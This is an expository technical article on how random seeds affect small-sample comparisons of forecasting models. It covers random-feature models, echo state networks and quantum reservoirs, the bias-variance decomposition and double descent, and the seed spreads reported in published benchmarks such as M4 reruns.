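# Seed-to-seed variance in small-sample comparisons of forecasting models

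## What a seed fixes and why a comparison can depend on it

A random seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, which a program uses to make random choices. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, so it fixes every choice based on them. Many forecasting models depend on such choices. Some contain random weights that are never adjusted, and most neural networks start training from random weights. Two runs of the same model on the same data can therefore produce different forecasts, with different accuracy, when only the seed changes. A model's *seed spread* is the standard deviation of its score across seeds, with the data, settings and test period held constant. If the seed spread is about as large as the gap between two models' scores, a comparison that runs each model once can rank them in the wrong order.

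The effect appears even in a model small enough to work out by hand. Take the forecast a·tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. A random-number generator sets w, and the modeller fits only a. The training data consist of one point, x = 1 with y = 1, so an exact fit requires a = 1/tanh(w). The forecast at x = 2 is then tanh(2w)/tanh(w). Suppose the true value there is 1.4.

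A *draw* is one realisation of a model's random weights, produced by one seed. The first seed gives w = 0.5 and a forecast of 1.648, which misses by 0.25. The second gives w = 2, and the curve has almost flattened out by x = 1, so the forecast is only 1.037 and misses by 0.36. A benchmark method with no random element forecasts 1.1 and misses by 0.30, so it is less accurate than the first draw and more accurate than the second.

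Both draws pass exactly through the training point, so there is no basis in the training data for preferring either. They differ only in how the curve continues beyond the data. Positive values of w between about 0.45 and 1.50 beat the benchmark, and the rest lose to it. The average error over the two draws is 0.306, slightly worse than the benchmark's 0.30, so a modeller who ran only the first would report the wrong winner. This is a *ranking reversal*, in which the model that is worse on average over seeds scores better in the runs compared. Its probability depends on the gap between two models relative to their seed spreads.

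### Random features and reservoirs

Working models of this type replace the single tanh with hundreds or thousands of random functions. A *random-feature model* passes its inputs through fixed random nonlinear functions and fits only a linear combination of the results. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, describe it as a two-layer neural network with fixed weights in the first layer. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, a study of stock-return forecasts, writes the model as

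f(x) = (1/√p) · [θ₁φ(x, w₁) + … + θₚφ(x, wₚ)]

Here φ is a nonlinear function that the modeller picks, the p weight vectors w₁ to wₚ come from the generator, and the data determine only the coefficients θ. The usual fitting method is ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Put the feature values (scaled by 1/√p) in a matrix Z, with one row per training observation and one column per feature, and the outcomes in a vector y. The solution is

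θ̂ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. A positive λ pulls the coefficients toward zero and guarantees that the inverse exists even when the features outnumber the observations. A new seed replaces every column of Z, so the regression has a different set of explanatory variables to work with.

Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, used a model of this kind to time the US stock market from month to month. They turned 15 predictors into 600 features, each either sin(γw·G) or cos(γw·G), where G holds the predictors. The generator draws each w from a normal distribution, and the modeller sets γ, which controls how nonlinear the features are. Coqueret and Laguerre considered it important to cancel the noise from the random features by averaging over many draws, and they used 500.

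A *reservoir* adds memory. It is a fixed, randomly built recurrent system, meaning that its state at one time step feeds into its state at the next, and those states serve as features for a forecast. The standard software version is the *echo state network* (ESN), a random recurrent neural network with a trained linear output. Let u(t) be the input at time t, for instance the previous observation, and x(t) the vector of states. Apart from a constant term, Lukoševičius (2012), in *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks*, and Häußer (2026), in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, use the same update:

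s(t) = tanh(V u(t) + W x(t−1))

x(t) = (1 − α) x(t−1) + α s(t)

V holds the input weights and W the recurrent weights, and both are random. The leak rate α, above 0 and at most 1, sets how far the state moves toward the new value s(t) at each step. At α = 1, s(t) replaces the old state. A smaller α makes the state change more slowly, so older inputs affect it for longer. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of W. To produce W, the program draws a random matrix, divides it by its spectral radius and multiplies the result by the target ρ. With a larger ρ, past inputs usually influence the state for longer.

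The *readout* is the output layer trained on the states. It is normally the ridge regression above, with the states and a constant in the rows of Z. The modeller chooses α, ρ and the size of the reservoir, and the seed determines V and W. Under one of Häußer's settings, the reservoir for a series of 100 months has 40 units. It has 40 random input weights and a recurrent matrix of 1,600 entries, half of them zero, which makes about 840 random numbers compared with 41 fitted coefficients. Two seeds give recurrent matrices with the same spectral radius but otherwise unrelated entries.

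The settings are not fully separate from the random draw, because changing the reservoir can also change the penalty. Lukoševičius advises choosing the penalty separately for each specific reservoir, since the best value can differ by orders of magnitude between reservoirs. Häußer's procedure picks the penalty from a list of randomly generated candidates.

A *quantum reservoir* replaces the matrix recursion with a fixed, random quantum system and uses measurements of that system as features. Only a simple linear readout needs training, as Pandey (2026) explains in *A Quantum Reservoir Architecture for Chaotic Forecasting*. In *Quantum Recurrent Architectures for Financial Time Series Prediction*, Maheshwari, Hellstern and colleagues (2026) built a version in which a four-qubit circuit applies random rotations to the encoded input, and three measurements per qubit give twelve features.

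### Trained networks and deterministic benchmarks

In a fully trained network, training changes all the random initial weights, but the seed determines where the search for good weights begins, and different starting points can lead to different final models. According to Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, the seed may also determine which training examples go into each minibatch (the small batch of data used for a single adjustment of the weights) and which units dropout randomly switches off during training. Bethard points out that there is no intuitive reason to expect one seed to do better than another, which sets the seed apart from settings such as the learning rate.

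"Ten seeds" can therefore describe different experiments. Maheshwari and colleagues ran every model with seeds 0 to 9. The seeds set the starting weights and the order of the minibatches in their long short-term memory networks (LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network), but in their reservoir models they set the reservoir itself. Training can partly correct a poor start in an LSTM, whereas training a linear readout cannot change the features the reservoir supplies.

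A *deterministic benchmark* is a forecasting method with no random element, so its error is the same under any seed. Maheshwari and colleagues used three: repeating the last value, repeating the value from twelve months earlier, and SARIMA, a seasonal autoregressive model. SARIMA had a root mean squared error of 0.1018 on their test data. Like the forecast of 1.1 in the hand-worked example, it gives a fixed result, and the other models' results can fall above or below it depending on the seed.

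Some models look deterministic only because their random choices were made earlier, during training. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) compares five network architectures, retrained under three seeds, with a seasonal forecast that repeats past values and with Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model. It treats the last two as fixed references. Chronos-2 is fixed for its users, but its developers also trained it from some starting point, and the benchmark cannot show how another of their training runs would have scored. On each of three measures and four datasets, the same architecture led under all three seeds.

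### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters score a model on a *test window*, a stretch of data that they hold back from training. Suppose that it contains h observations yₜ with forecasts ŷₜ. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/h) · Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²

and the root mean squared error, RMSE, is its square root, which has the same units as the series. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides the average absolute error in the test window by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the training data:

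MASE = [(1/h) · Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|] / [average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training data]

The naive forecast repeats the last value when m = 1, or the value from the same month a year earlier when m = 12. Lower is better for all three measures. MASE can be compared across series with different units because the scale cancels. Its denominator is the naive method's error in the training period, so a value below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a model beat the naive method in the test period. In the test window used by Maheshwari and colleagues, the seasonal naive forecast itself has a MASE of 1.034.

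When a model is run with several seeds, its overall RMSE depends on whether the square root is taken before or after averaging. The quantum reservoir in that study has an average MSE of 0.01395 over ten seeds, whose square root is 0.1181, while its average RMSE is 0.1176. The average of the square roots is always lower than the square root of the average unless every seed gives the same score. The difference here is small but larger than some of the gaps between the LSTMs in the same study, so anyone comparing such figures needs to know which order was used.

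### What "small sample" can mean

A "small sample" can mean a short training history, a short test window or a small number of series. These affect the comparison at different stages.

A short training history gives the random weights more influence over the forecast, because the data rule out fewer of the curves that a draw can produce. The hand-worked example is the extreme case, with one observation. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) examines a financial forecasting model that comes close to it, with 12,000 random features and a training window of 12 months. Business series are often short too, and Häußer mentions reorganisations, structural breaks and new products as reasons, since all of them can make older records useless.

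A short test window makes every score a noisy estimate of future accuracy, including the score of a deterministic benchmark. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of a model's performance on the same 18 months, but it does not reduce the noise that comes from testing on so few months.

Running several seeds can settle how models rank on the series tested, but if there are few series, the ranking may not hold on others. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the activity of populations of neurons, treats uncertainty from seeds separately from uncertainty from the choice of series. Three of its architectures, each trained under three seeds, had seed spreads of at most 0.0003, while the gap between one of them and a close rival was about 0.020. Seed noise of that size could hardly explain the gap, although the rival was not among the models retrained. The scores come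 from 39 recording sessions, and variation between sessions is a larger source of uncertainty than the seeds.

Averaging over many series also hides some of a seed's effect. Häußer found that average accuracy over 2,400 monthly series changed little from seed to seed, but the forecast for an individual series could change visibly. Someone forecasting a single product could therefore get a visibly different forecast by changing the seed.

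Maheshwari and colleagues had 96 months of revenue for one product and used a statistical generator to produce a series of 1,056 months. That gave them 739 months for training and 159 for testing, but still only one series. As they acknowledge, the test errors measure accuracy on the generator's output rather than on observed revenue.

### Repeatable is not representative

Many researchers choose one seed and keep it. Of 85 language-processing papers that Bethard collected in 2021, 24 did so. A fixed seed keeps the reservoir the same while the modeller tries different leak rates, so any change in the score comes from the leak rate. Lukoševičius recommends a fixed seed for this purpose because it makes experiments "deterministically repeatable", and suggests averaging over several reservoirs as an alternative or an addition. But Bethard notes that the software library TensorFlow has a history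 of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable, but the score still comes from a single draw. The tanh model with w = 0.5 misses by 0.25 and beats the benchmark on every rerun, but rerunning it doesn't show how the model would perform with w = 2. Lukoševičius names two dangers of relying on a single reservoir. The reservoir may be below average, or the modeller may tune the settings to it and find that they don't suit another.

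Häußer's results look like an instance of the second danger. Häußer chose the settings of the ESN with seed 42, then reran them on the same series with 30 seeds, including 42. Seed 42 came first on the monthly data, with an average MASE of 0.878 against a median of 0.889 over all 30, and tied for first on the quarterly data. A seed picked in advance would rank first out of 30 by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Häußer rightly warns against concluding that the number 42 is special. Seed 42 probably did well because the settings were chosen for their performance with that seed's reservoirs. The advantage is only about 1 percent, so it has little effect on Häußer's conclusions, but it would matter in a comparison of models whose scores differ by less than that.

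*OrangeTree* (2026) presents a forecasting model built from linear and tree-based parts. Its experiments use one fixed seed unless otherwise specified, with a check over five seeds on three datasets. On ETTm1, the model's average MSE is 0.366 with a seed spread of 0.001, and the best rival has 0.377, so the choice of seed hardly matters. On the smaller dataset ETTh1, the average is 0.432 and the best rival has 0.438. This gap of 0.006 is narrower than the seed spread of 0.008, so a single run could plausibly have scored better or worse than the rival. The comparison does not include the rivals' seed spreads.

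## How random weights turn into forecast error

In the hand-worked example, one draw's forecast of 1.648 was above the true value of 1.4, and the other's forecast of 1.037 was below it. Their average, 1.342, misses by only 0.06. Most of the model's error therefore comes from differences between its draws, and an exact identity can be used to calculate how much they contribute.

### The mean-error identity

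Hold the training data, the settings and the test window fixed, and let only the seed vary. Write fₛ for the forecast from seed s, f̄ for the average forecast over all possible draws, and y for the outcome. The error of one draw is then

y − fₛ = (y − f̄) − (fₛ − f̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (y − f̄)², (fₛ − f̄)² and a cross term, −2(y − f̄)(fₛ − f̄). Only fₛ − f̄ changes with the seed, and it averages zero over draws because f̄ is the average. The cross term therefore disappears when we average over draws. Averaging over the test window as well gives

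mean MSE over draws = MSE of the averaged forecast + draw variance

Here *draw variance* means the variance of the forecasts across draws at each test point, averaged over the test points. If the two tanh draws were the only possible ones, the identity would be 0.0968 = 0.0033 + 0.0935, so draw variance would account for 97 percent of the mean squared error. The benchmark's squared error is 0.0900, which is lower than the model's average of 0.0968 but much higher than the averaged forecast's 0.0033.

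*Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (Jacot, Simsek and colleagues, 2020) uses this decomposition and points out that it needs no probabilistic assumption about the training data. That matters for forecasting because successive observations are rarely independent. The decomposition also holds for any model with a random element, including a fully trained network.

The average error over draws equals the error of the averaged forecast plus the variance of the forecasts across draws only for squared error. The average absolute error over draws also can't be lower than the absolute error of the averaged forecast, but the gap between them is not a variance.

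Averaging scores is different from averaging forecasts. *Online training of Echo State Networks to predict chaotic dynamical systems* (2026) gives the average error over 20 random networks for each combination of reservoir size and connectivity. This average estimates the typical error of a single network, including the part due to disagreement among the networks, but not the error of the 20 networks' averaged forecast.

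### Draw variance and seed spread

Draw variance raises a model's mean error, while seed spread makes a comparison of single runs unreliable. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose two draws forecast 1.1 and 1.7 when the truth is 1.4. Both miss by 0.30, so the seed spread is zero, yet the draw variance is 0.09 and accounts for the entire squared error.

The length of the test window also matters. Let B be the MSE of the averaged forecast and V the draw variance. If the draws' deviations from the averaged forecast are normal, with the same variance at every test point and no dependence between points, the seed spread of the MSE over h test points is

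√[(4BV + 2V²)/h]

With B = 0.9 and V = 0.1, the mean MSE is 1.0 for any window. The seed spread falls from 0.145 with 18 test months to 0.049 with 159, because a draw's lucky and unlucky forecasts partly cancel in the longer window. If a draw instead shifts every forecast by the same amount, the effects don't cancel, and the seed spread is 0.141 for any window length, provided the averaged forecast's errors average zero.

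Very large models can have a small seed spread for a related reason. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, note that in some high-dimensional settings the scores of individual draws concentrate around their mean. Two draws can still produce different values for a particular forecast. Similarly, in Häußer's monthly series, average accuracy was stable while individual forecasts changed visibly.

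### Weights, data and their interaction

The identity describes one training set. A different training set would give a different draw variance, so explaining where that variance comes from means treating the data as random too. Adlam and Pennington separate three sources of randomness: the random weights P, the sampled training inputs X, and the noise ε in the training outcomes, which machine-learning papers call labels. For noise-free test outcomes, the mean squared error is

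B + V_P + V_X + V_ε + V_PX + V_Pε + V_Xε + V_PXε

In this formula, B is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the forecast over all three sources. V_P is the variance across weights after averaging the forecast over all training sets, and V_X and V_ε are the equivalents for inputs and noise. The terms with several subscripts are interactions. For example, V_PX is the variance that weights and inputs explain together, minus V_P and V_X.

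A table of four forecasts for the same test point shows what a pure interaction looks like:

| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Seed 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each seed's forecasts average 2 over the training sets, so neither seed generally forecasts high or low. The forecasts for each training set also average 2 over the seeds. The forecasts still have a variance of 1, all of which comes from the particular pairing of seed and training set.

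A forecaster with one training set and many seeds can't separate this interaction from V_P. On average over training sets, the draw variance they measure is V_P + V_PX + V_Pε + V_PXε. A forecaster with one seed and many training sets would measure a different sum that includes the same interactions between weights and data. Adlam and Pennington warn that the first sum can therefore be mistaken for "variance due to optimization" and the second for "variance due to sampling".

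Their theorem gives the size of each term for random-feature regression when the numbers of training points, inputs and features all grow in proportion. It assumes that the inputs are independent normal variables and that the outcome is a linear function of them plus noise. Without a ridge penalty, V_PX and V_PXε become infinite at the point where the model first becomes able to fit the training data exactly, while every other term stays finite. V_PX doesn't depend on label noise, so the error peaks there even with perfectly measured outcomes, and noise makes the peak worse through V_PXε.

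### Why error peaks when features match training points

A linear readout with fewer features than training points usually cannot fit every point exactly. When the two numbers are equal, normally exactly one set of coefficients fits every point, and those coefficients may be huge.

An example with two training points and two features shows this. Suppose one draw of the random weights gives feature values (1, 1) at the first point and (1, 1.01) at the second, and the outcomes are 1 and 1.1. The only coefficients that fit both outcomes exactly are −9 and 10. If a second draw gives 0.99 instead of 1.01 and everything else stays the same, the coefficients are 11 and −10. At a new point where the features are 1 and 1.2 in both draws, the forecast is 3 with the first draw and −1 with the second.

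The features are almost identical at the two training points, so the regression has to magnify a difference of 0.01 to fit a difference of 0.1 in the outcomes. The matrix Z of feature values is then nearly singular, meaning its smallest singular value is close to zero. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, uses this smallest singular value to explain where the peak lies.

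The problem comes from the combination of features and training data. Two features might differ clearly if either the training points or the features themselves were changed, which is why the divergence appears in the interaction terms. The draw with coefficients −9 and 10 happens to do badly on this training set and might do well on another.

Beyond the threshold, where features outnumber training points, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. Each added feature allows more exact fits, so the smallest sum of squares falls. Ribeiro, Hendriks and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Occam's Razor in System Identification*, saw this in a simulated dynamical system with 400 training points. The coefficients were largest at 400 features and shrank steadily as more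 were added. The test error also fell again beyond the peak, a pattern known as double descent.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, add an explanation of why the peak survives without label noise. Random nonlinear features can't represent the target perfectly, and the part they miss acts like noise. At the threshold the model fits that remainder as well. With more features, the effect spreads over many coefficients and largely averages out.

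Their account differs from Adlam and Pennington's only in how it groups the variance terms. It attributes the peak to "noise variance" and "initialization variance". The initialization variance equals V_P + V_PX, and the noise variance includes V_PXε, so both contain a term that diverges.

*Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) reports that a nearly linear model can have another peak where the number of training points equals the number of input variables, in addition to the one where it equals the number of features. A model with 15 predictors and only mildly nonlinear features could therefore be unstable with about 15 training observations, even if it has hundreds of features.

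### What more features do

As the number of features grows, a random-feature model approaches kernel ridge regression, which has no random element. The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between a random feature's values at inputs x and x′. Jacot and colleagues study features that are independent draws from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. For these features, two of their results lead to a simple formula for the draw variance when there is no ridge penalty.

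Let N be the number of training points and p the number of features, with p at least N. Every draw then fits the training data exactly. Given a draw's feature values at the training inputs, its forecast at a new input x has the same mean as every other draw's and a variance of ‖θ̂‖²K̃/p. Here ‖θ̂‖² is the sum of squared coefficients, and K̃ is the variance of a random feature at x once its values at the training inputs are known. For normal features, a standard result on random matrices gives the average of ‖θ̂‖² as p·yᵀK⁻¹y/(p − N − 1), where K is now the matrix of kernel values at the training inputs. The draw variance at x is therefore

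K̃ · yᵀK⁻¹y / (p − N − 1)

For example, suppose N = 100, K̃ = 0.5, and the outcomes follow a noise-free Gaussian process with the same kernel. Then yᵀK⁻¹y averages 100, and the averaged forecast has a mean squared error of 0.5 for any p.

| Features | Draw variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| 201 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,101 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The draw variance depends on how many more features than training points the model has. Going from 111 to 201 features therefore cuts the variance by a factor of ten, even though the model less than doubles in size. With 100 or 101 features the average variance is infinite. Each draw still gives a finite forecast, but rare draws with enormous coefficients dominate the average, and a handful of seeds could easily include none of them.

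By the same formula, with 12,000 features and 12 months of training data, the draw variance would be about a thousandth of the averaged forecast's squared error. A very large number of features can therefore remove most of the influence the draw has when the training history is short, though the averaged forecast may still be poor.

Results from d'Ascoli and colleagues for independent normal inputs follow the same curve. Near the threshold, the error grows in proportion to 1/(p/N − 1). Far beyond it, initialisation variance falls toward zero in inverse proportion to the number of features. With almost no penalty, bias and sampling variance stay constant past the threshold, and part of the noise variance never disappears, so a model with enough features can be inaccurate even when the seed no longer matters. The derivation relied on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but Loureiro,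 Gerbelot and colleagues later justified the results rigorously for ridge regression in *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners* (2022).

Trained networks follow this theory only to the extent that training leaves their weights close to the starting values. In 2020, d'Ascoli and colleagues forced the weights of a five-layer image classifier to stay near their starting values, and it behaved much like a random-feature model. When they let the weights move further, the error of 20 networks' averaged predictions dipped near the threshold and then rose, instead of levelling off past it as before. The formula above is therefore a poor guide to the draw variance of an ordinary LSTM.

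### What the ridge penalty does

A ridge penalty removes the infinite peak by shrinking large coefficients. In the example with two training points, λ = 0.1 changes the forecasts from 3 and −1 to 1.125 and 1.129, but both draws now miss the second training outcome by about 0.07.

Jacot and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive penalty λ and a fixed ratio of features to training points, the draw variance is at most a constant divided by p. The constant grows without limit as λ approaches zero. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) likewise links the peak to the size of the coefficients and predicts that a well-chosen penalty will reduce or eliminate it.

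Using few features also has an effect much like an additional penalty. Jacot and colleagues show that the average over all draws is close to kernel ridge regression with an *effective* penalty λ̃, which solves

λ̃ = λ + (λ̃/p) · Σ dᵢ/(λ̃ + dᵢ)

where the dᵢ are the N eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. If they all equal 1 and λ = 0.01, the effective penalty is 0.105 with as many features as training points, 0.020 with twice as many and 0.011 with eleven times as many. Two models with the same λ but different numbers of features therefore differ in bias as well as in draw variance. Matching them requires a smaller λ for the smaller model.

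### How far two draws disagree

Loureiro and colleagues express the same variance using pairs of models that share a training set but have independent random weights. The draw variance is q₀ − q₁, where q₀ is the average square of one model's forecast and q₁ is the average product of the two models' forecasts. In their ridge example, the peak in error comes entirely from q₀, while the error of the averaged forecast changes smoothly with the number of features.

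The mean squared difference between two draws' forecasts is 2(q₀ − q₁), which gives a quick way to estimate draw variance. Two runs are enough for a first estimate. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes, so a forecaster can do it before the test period is over, but it can't show which draw is better.

For models that predict one of two classes, Loureiro and colleagues show that two draws disagree with probability arccos(q₁/q₀)/π. The formula also applies to forecasts of whether a series will rise or fall, if the two underlying forecasts are jointly normal with mean zero. The draws disagree in 14 percent of cases when the ratio q₁/q₀ is 0.9, and still in 4.5 percent when it is 0.99.

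### What a draw changes in a reservoir

In a reservoir, a new draw changes how the model remembers as well as which functions of the inputs it computes. The mechanism is easiest to see without the tanh function and with a leak rate of 1. The state at time T is then

x(T) = V u(T) + W V u(T−1) + W² V u(T−2) + …

An input from k steps ago reaches the readout only through WᵏV. Each eigenvalue μ of the recurrent matrix W corresponds to a pattern of activity whose size is multiplied by |μ| at each step. After 12 steps, 28 percent of the pattern is left if |μ| = 0.9, but only 0.02 percent if |μ| = 0.5.

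Rescaling W to a spectral radius of 0.9 fixes the largest of these factors but leaves the others random, so one draw may have several slowly fading patterns and another only one or two. The random input weights also affect how strongly each pattern responds. Complex eigenvalues produce damped oscillations, so draws differ in which cycle lengths they respond to most. In a reservoir of 40 units, these differences could affect how well the readout captures last year's seasonal pattern.

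The states also tend to be collinear, since all the units respond to the same recent inputs. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) finds that a large linear ESN is equivalent to ridge regression on past inputs, with exponentially declining weights for older ones. The ESN's states effectively vary in only a few directions, however many units it has. In the paper's experiments, ordinary random projections showed a clear error peak when the number of features matched the number of training sequences, but linear ESNs showed none. An earlier paper by the same team, *A Random Matrix Perspective of Echo State Networks* (2025), reports that the peak can return if the weights on older inputs don't decline and the ridge penalty is close to zero.

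A reservoir can be sensitive to its seed even without a peak. The readout needs large coefficients to use directions in which the states barely vary, and the penalty λ controls how large those coefficients can get. A new seed changes those directions and how much the states vary along them. This probably helps explain Lukoševičius's observation that the best penalty can differ by orders of magnitude between reservoirs.

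### Feeding forecasts back as inputs

Many reservoirs forecast several steps ahead by using each forecast as the next input. A small difference between two draws then affects every later step. Suppose that their one-step forecasts differ by δ when they receive the same input, and that a change of 1 in the input changes the next forecast by a. After k steps, the difference between the draws is

δ · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹)

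Over 12 steps this is 7.2δ for a = 0.9, 12δ for a = 1 and 21.4δ for a = 1.1. Draw variance depends on the square of the difference, so it grows by factors of about 51, 144 and 457. Real models are nonlinear, so a varies along the path and the growth eventually stops, for instance when the two forecasts move independently within the normal range of the series.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared one-step forecasts with recursive ones, again using 400 training points and repeating each feature count ten times. With 400 features, the one-step error on the training data was close to zero, but the recursive error was not. The feature matrix was so close to singular that rounding errors affected the coefficients, and the recursion accumulated those errors. The recursive training error approached zero only with more features. Differences that don't show up in a one-step score can therefore have a large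 effect 12 steps ahead.

Chaotic systems are the extreme case, because tiny differences grow exponentially. Researchers use Lyapunov times to measure how long forecasts of these systems stay accurate. One Lyapunov time is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. *Robust Optimization and Validation of Echo State Networks for learning chaotic dynamics* (2021) compared 50 random reservoirs and found that the best settings varied considerably between them. When all the reservoirs used the same settings, some forecast accurately for less than one Lyapunov time.

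Recursive forecasts vary with the starting point as well as the seed. Mahata, Padhi and Apte (2023), in *Variability of echo state network prediction horizon for partially observed dynamical systems*, found that an ESN's forecasts stayed accurate for widely different lengths of time depending on the starting point. Running many seeds from one starting point would measure the variance across seeds there, but it wouldn't show whether the models rank the same from other starting points.

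A reservoir designed without random weights is identical in every realisation, so its mean error contains no draw variance. *Minimal Deterministic Echo State Networks Outperform Random Reservoirs in Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) tested such a design on chaotic systems. Whether it beats a random reservoir depends on how well that one design suits the series.

### Where dependence in time limits the theory

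The mean-error identity holds for any time series because it treats the data as fixed. The formula with p − N − 1 also allows dependent data, so it can apply to a random-feature model whose inputs are past values of a series, but it requires independent Gaussian features. Jacot and colleagues expect their results to extend to other types of features, and their experiments with random Fourier features gave similar results when features outnumbered training points.

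A reservoir doesn't meet that requirement because its units are connected through W. The state of each unit depends on the others, so adding a unit changes the existing features. The draw variance of a reservoir with 1,101 units and 100 training points could be well above or below the value in the table.

Adlam and Pennington, d'Ascoli and colleagues, and Loureiro and colleagues make stronger assumptions in their results about where variance comes from, including that training points are independent. If a forecaster uses the last 12 months as inputs, each training row shares 11 values with the row before. An exact fit still generally requires as many features as rows, but nearly identical rows can make the feature matrix almost singular even when the numbers of features and rows differ. The peak may then be wider than the theory predicts, or in a different place.

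Moakher and colleagues allow dependence within a sequence, but they assume many independent training sequences and use only the final state of each. A business forecaster usually has one series and trains on the state at every time step. *The Asymptotic Performance of Linear Echo State Neural Networks* (2016) analyses training on a single sequence, but only for a linear network and in the limit of many units. For a small nonlinear reservoir trained on one series, these theories explain why draws differ, but estimating how much they differ requires running more seeds.

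## How large the spread is in published comparisons

Studies that rerun a forecasting model under many seeds report very different spreads. Across thousands of business series, changing the seed typically altered the average error by about half a percent. For chaotic systems, some runs tracked the true path for hundreds of steps, while others with the same settings soon left it and settled at a fixed point. Much of the difference comes from how many forecasts a study averages into its score and how badly a single run can fail.

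### Averages over thousands of series

Häußer provides the clearest large-sample case. The data come from the M4 competition's public collection of 100,000 series, mainly from business and economics. Häußer reran the chosen echo state network settings with 30 seeds on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series, none longer than 20 years. The networks forecast 18 months or 8 quarters ahead, using each forecast as the next input.

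| | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean MASE of any seed | 0.878 | 1.078 |
| Highest mean MASE of any seed | 0.907 | 1.089 |
| Average over the 30 seeds | 0.889 | 1.083 |
| Seed spread | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Häußer lists the score of every seed, and the averages and seed spreads in the table are calculated from those scores. The spread is about 0.6 percent of the average score for monthly data and 0.3 percent for quarterly data.

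These figures are small partly because a draw that does badly on one series may do well on another. If a draw's effect on each series is independent of its effect on the others, the seed spread of an average over n series is the spread for a typical single series divided by √n. Working backwards from the monthly scores, excluding the one seed that had an extreme error, gives a spread of about 0.20 for a single series, which is more than a fifth of the average MASE. On the same assumption, the seed spread would be 0.02 for a comparison on 100 series and 0.06 for one on 10 series.

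The true figure for one series could be lower. If series of the same length share a reservoir under a given seed, they also share part of the seed's effect, and less of it cancels in the average. But in Häußer's plots of one monthly and one quarterly series, the 30 forecasts clearly differ in level and in how they develop over the horizon. A forecaster with a single series, as in Maheshwari and colleagues' ten-seed revenue study, has no other series to average out the seed's effect.

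The best seed also depends on the measure. On the quarterly data, seeds 42 and 622 tied for the lowest mean MASE, but seed 602 had the lowest median MASE. Häußer also used the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each forecast error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. Seed 623 had the lowest mean sMAPE, and seed 900 had the lowest median sMAPE. A reservoir that was better than the rest would probably lead on more than one of these measures.

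### One failed forecast in 72,000

Seed 840 had the highest monthly score, 0.907, and the next highest was 0.894. Häußer traced the difference to a single series on which seed 840 had a MASE of 60.4, while no other seed had an error above 8.5 on any monthly series.

One error of 60.4 adds 0.025 to an average over 2,400 series, which is about six times the spread of the other 29 seeds. Without that series, seed 840 would average about 0.882, and only two seeds would score lower. Even with an error of 8.5 on that series, it would average about 0.885, better than the median seed.

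Seed 840 ranks last of 30 on mean MASE but second on mean sMAPE. One failure has a limited effect on mean sMAPE because sMAPE cannot exceed 200 percent for any forecast, whereas MASE has no upper limit. The seed's median MASE is 0.717, near the middle of the range from 0.707 to 0.730.

The search for settings did not reveal this failure because it used only seed 42. Häußer tried 1,320 combinations of settings, 960 of which had a spectral radius of 0.9 or less. Over the 2,400 monthly series, those 960 combinations produced 2.3 million sets of forecasts, with a largest MASE of 11.2. Larger errors, up to 154.7, occurred only with a spectral radius of 1.0 or more. Seed 840 failed at exactly 0.9, a value that seemed safe from these results.

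### Settings chosen on one seed

Häußer's 30 best monthly settings, ranked on seed 42, have mean MASEs from 0.878 to 0.890. When only the seed changes, the best setting's mean MASE ranges from 0.878 to 0.907, or to 0.894 without seed 840. The choice of seed therefore affects mean MASE at least as much as the choice among these 30 settings. The quarterly results are similar, ranging from 1.078 to 1.085 across the 30 best settings and from 1.078 to 1.089 across the 30 seeds.

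The winning monthly setting averages 0.889 over all the seeds, a score that would have tied for 27th place in the original ranking. That doesn't mean 26 settings are better, because their scores also come from seed 42 and some of them probably benefited from it too. Finding the best of the 30 would require running each with several seeds.

One seed was still enough to rule out poor settings. Averaged over the other settings, the monthly MASE was 1.047 with a leak rate of 0.1 and 0.935 with a rate of 0.9. It was 0.932 with a spectral radius of 0.8 and 1.099 with a radius of 1.2. Both differences are more than 20 times the seed spread. Reservoir size changed the average by at most 0.008, less than twice the seed spread.

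The same distinction applies to Häußer's comparison with other methods, which used a separate sample of 2,400 monthly series. The ESN had a mean MASE of 0.898, between the statistical models ARIMA at 0.897 and TBATS at 0.899. If the seed spread on these series is also about 0.005, the ESN could place anywhere from second to fifth with a score within two spreads of 0.898. ES-RNN, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a trained recurrent network, came first with 0.870, and its position is much safer because its lead of 0.028 over the ESN is more than five seed spreads. Häußer took the ES-RNN forecasts from the published competition results, so the seed spread of ES-RNN is unknown.

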